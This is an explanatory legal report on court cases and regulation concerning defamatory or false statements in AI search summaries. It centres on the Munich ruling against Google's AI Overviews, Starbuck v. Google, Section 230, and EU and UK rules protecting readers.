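On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. The AI Overview answered yes and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands.

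The overview had mixed up the publisher with other companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher. Another search six days later returned similar accusations.

The publisher and its subsidiary complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. On February 10 the overview still contained much the same claims, and on February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews were different and included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. On May 28, the court ordered Google not to repeat most of the accusations.

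### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) gave most weight to the claims in the overview that appeared in none of the linked pages. No linked page connected the publisher with the other companies. The court also took into account that the overview opened with "Yes", sorted its material under its own headings and added advice. The court attributed the statements to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

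The court held that the reasons for protecting ordinary search results did not apply to AI overviews. It reasoned that Google can compare an overview with the pages it cites without contacting their authors, and that people can manage without overviews because lists of links already make the web usable.

The court also worried about leaving victims with no remedy. The publisher could not sue the websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google only had to remove obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

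This reasoning is weaker when an overview accurately repeats a false accusation from a blog. The victim could then sue the blogger, and Google would have added no new claim, though readers would be just as misled. Since cited pages support most of what overviews say, the typical false claim may well come from an outside source.

The judgment suggests how the court would handle such a case. A few of the accusations, such as ignoring customers' letters, may have come from online reviews. The court still held Google responsible because the company had reworded them as its own statements and could not show they were true.

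### Could readers have checked the links?

Google argued that users can see the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that whoever makes a false statement is not excused because readers could disprove it through research. German press law already applies this principle to front pages, because many people read a headline without opening the newspaper. An overview is also complete in itself, and the court found no hint in this one that it might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

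The court relied on earlier judgments rather than research about readers. The research also supports the court's view, because readers rarely open the links in a summary.

### What the injunction does not do

The order protects two companies against a list of specific claims, and Google risks a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one. The order awards no damages and doesn't require Google to tell earlier readers that they were misled.

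It is also an interim order, which courts issue quickly and on a lower standard of proof than a full trial requires. The publisher supplied a sworn statement that it had no connection with the other companies, and Google offered no real evidence against this, so the court treated the claimed connection as false.

Google won on two claims. The first was that the publisher worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not think this damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publisher had not shown it to be false. The second was that the publisher sold subscriptions dishonestly and collected debts. The court found that neither overview contained that statement, and said it could not ban a conclusion that readers might draw themselves.

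The court may have overlooked the last sentence of the January 20 overview, which, as the judgment reproduces it, warns of a known scheme that sells subscriptions dishonestly and collects debts. Or the judges may have read it as describing the scheme, not the publisher. Either way, the principle they applied limits what defamation law can do about beliefs. A summary could lead readers to a false opinion through a series of acceptable sentences, and a court could do nothing about the opinion itself.

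The judgment also leaves open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains. The answer made no difference to the publisher, which had complained twice, but for everyone else it determines whether Google must prevent false statements or only deal with the ones people report.

Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, June 12, 2026). No appeal decision seems to have been published since. The Federal Court of Justice can't settle the question through this case, because interim injunction cases can't reach it under German procedure. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno expects the court to take up the issue in an unfair competition case from Hamm instead.

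### A Berlin court saw the same product differently

Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026) described AI Overviews in almost the opposite way. A perfume company had sued because overviews and AI Mode answers named cheaper imitations of its scents. The court held that a reasonably attentive user sees the summaries as a new format for search results, not as Google's own content, and that Google has no decisive influence on what they contain.

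The two rulings may be compatible, according to the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026). The Berlin case was about trademarks, so the court had to decide whether Google was using the perfume names in its own advertising. The Berlin summaries also stayed close to their sources, whereas the Munich overview invented a connection.

These differences explain why the perfume company lost and the publisher mostly won, but not why the courts disagreed about whether Google controlled the output. Both courts also described what a reasonable user understands without citing evidence from users, so a good survey could help the next court.

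Vetrugno's view that German courts are converging on liability may be premature, given the Berlin decision. In one case he cites, from September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the overview was not false, PPC Land reports. Another, from Hamburg, concerned a chatbot, which people choose to consult.

### What *Starbuck v. Google* is about

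On July 24, 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss conservative activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google. Starbuck's *Complaint* (2025) accuses the company of spreading "radioactive lies" about him for nearly two years. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between August and October 2025, including that he had committed sexual assault and taken part in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Google does not argue that any of the statements is true.

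The judge's ruling, Adams's *Opinion* (2026), names Bard, Gemini and Gemma, which it collectively calls "Google AI", but not AI Overviews. People choose to consult those three chatbots, so the case is relevant here only because a suit over search summaries would raise many of the same legal questions.

All 22 statements at issue in Starbuck's suit against Google date from 2025, more than a year after Google merged Bard into Gemini. Bard's statements from 2023 are background, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard.

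The ruling doesn't show that Starbuck is likely to win, because at this stage a Delaware judge must assume his allegations are true and decide only whether he could succeed. For example, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI reported showing false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and Adams accepted that this might be true. The number is poor evidence, because a chatbot wouldn't normally have access to such records and could have invented it, just as it allegedly invented the accusations. Google made a similar objection, which the judge left for later.

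### Who has to be at fault?

The Munich court could order Google to stop without finding that anyone at the company had done anything wrong. Starbuck, however, must prove "actual malice" because both sides treat him as a public figure for this motion. This means proving that Google knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. He must also show that the people responsible for the statement had that state of mind.

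This is a strange test for AI text, because no employee reads an answer before it appears. A warning from the victim is probably the most practical way to show that someone knew an answer was false. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Adams had not seen the letters, so it is unclear outside the case whether they identified the same claims.

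In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because nothing showed that anyone at the company could have known its chatbot's output would probably be false. The chatbot had also displayed warnings about its accuracy. Adams declined to follow that decision at this stage because the Georgia court had evidence to consider and Starbuck says he had warned Google. She did not decide whether Google's own disclaimers protect it.

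In an American defamation case, a private person usually has to prove only carelessness, but having warned the company that the claim was false would make the case much stronger. Acting on a warning is harder for Google than for a website, which can delete the page. Google's software writes a new overview for each search, so the same false claim can return in different words.

Under Delaware law, Starbuck doesn't have to prove that anyone believed the statements, only that readers would understand them as damaging. But the Georgia court considered whether the recipient believed the chatbot, so courts disagree about whether belief matters.

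### Section 230 and AI answers

In its motion to dismiss, Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged that other people received the statements, that the company acted with malice, or that he suffered damage. It did not rely on Section 230, so the ruling leaves open whether that statute protects AI answers.

Liability depends on who provided the information. Section 230 protects a company from liability for other people's content, but anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing content counts as its provider. A company whose model composes new sentences seems to meet that definition. Google could reply that a summary condenses what other people wrote, much like the short snippets under its links.

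A court could reasonably accept Google's reply when an overview accurately summarizes its source and reject it when the overview invents a claim. Who is liable would then depend on whether the source made the claim. If a blog falsely accused the Munich publisher of fraud and an overview accurately repeated the accusation, Google might be protected, but protection would be much less likely if the overview invented it. During oral argument at the Supreme Court in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content would fall outside Section 230, but his remark was not a ruling.

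Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result.

### The people these cases leave out

Defamation law protects the person a false statement describes, and people who believed the statement appear in these cases only as witnesses. Adams mentions a woman who asked Starbuck whether an AI's account of assault allegations was true, and another person who believed Starbuck had joined the Capitol riot. Starbuck's lawyer acknowledged that both would probably have to testify. Neither could sue Google for defamation, because the statements were not about them.

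Many false statements aren't about anyone, so they can't defame anyone. If an overview wrongly tells the headache sufferer that ibuprofen is safe with his blood-pressure drug and he ends up in hospital, he has no defamation claim. He would have to show that Google owed him a duty of care. Jake Moffatt showed that Air Canada owed him one, but he was buying a ticket from the company that gave him the wrong answer, whereas Google sells nothing to the searcher.

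Courts have been reluctant to hold publishers responsible for bad advice to the public. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after using a guidebook to decide which wild mushrooms to eat. An American appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

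The mushroom case arguably doesn't apply to Google's overviews, because the publisher in that case had not written the book. If the Munich court is right that an overview is Google's own statement, Google is more like the author than the publisher. But a court could treat Google as the author without deciding that it owes every reader a duty of care.

Claimants would also have trouble proving what an overview said. The Munich publisher had saved copies, but people rarely take a screenshot of medical advice before following it, and repeating the search may not produce the same answer. A person who heard the advice from his sister would have even less evidence.

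Most people who pick up a false belief don't suffer a loss that a court could measure. If a million voters come to believe something untrue about a tax, the public may be worse off, but probably none of them could sue.

### EU and UK rules that might protect readers

Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to sue. The most relevant laws are the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the transparency duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act.

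| Law | Does it cover search summaries? | What does it require? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | Very probably, as part of Google Search | Assess and reduce risks to society, including public health and elections; pay for yearly independent audits | The European Commission, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Probably, though some duties may not fit | Tell people when they are interacting with an AI; mark AI text in a form that software can detect; disclose some AI text on matters of public interest | Mainly national authorities, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
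| UK digital markets law | Yes, both AI Overviews and AI Mode | Follow rules that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sets for Google's search business | The CMA, with fines of up to 10% of turnover; people who lose money through a breach can also sue |

The DSA comes closest to this report's subject because it covers effects on society as well as on individuals. In March 2024, the Commission asked Google Search and Microsoft's Bing how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including false information. But the law regulates how a company manages risk, so stating one wrong dose isn't a violation in itself. Users can complain to a national regulator and claim compensation for losses that a violation caused. To be compensated, the headache sufferer would have to prove that Google had managed its risks badly and that this failure, not just the wrong sentence, caused his injury.

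The AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for its transparency duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed giving products already on the market more time to add the required marks that software can read but readers can't see. Google's visible "AI Overview" label probably does much of what the other duties would require. An AI label had little effect on trust in Li and Aral's experiment, so stricter labeling might not change what readers believe. LG München I noted that, beyond what national law already allows, the Act gives an affected person only a right to complain to the authorities.

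In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) formally brought Google's search business under its new powers in October 2025. The rules it proposed the following January would let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews, require fair ranking, and make Google credit its sources properly. Better credit could help the few readers who check the sources. But the proposals are mainly about competition, and Google could comply with all of them and still show a false answer, such as the wrong dose of a drug.

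Competition law has offered even less in the United States, where a judge dismissed publishers' antitrust suits over AI Overviews on September 30, 2026. General disclosure laws don't always cover search summaries either. California's AI Transparency Act, as passed, covers AI-generated images, video and audio but not text.

### Could anyone sue on readers' behalf?

German consumer associations can sue over misleading commercial practices without having been misled themselves. This could help when an overview recommends a product under false pretenses. It is less promising for general information, because the practice must be aimed at promoting sales. LG Berlin II found that the perfume summaries increased other companies' sales only incidentally, and a summary about blood pressure might not promote anything.

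A new EU directive on defective products might help readers who are physically injured. It covers software, including AI systems and services offered for free, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. But under the directive, information is not a product. An injured reader could argue that an AI that writes the wrong dose is defective software, and Google could reply that the dose is only information. Courts will have to settle the question.
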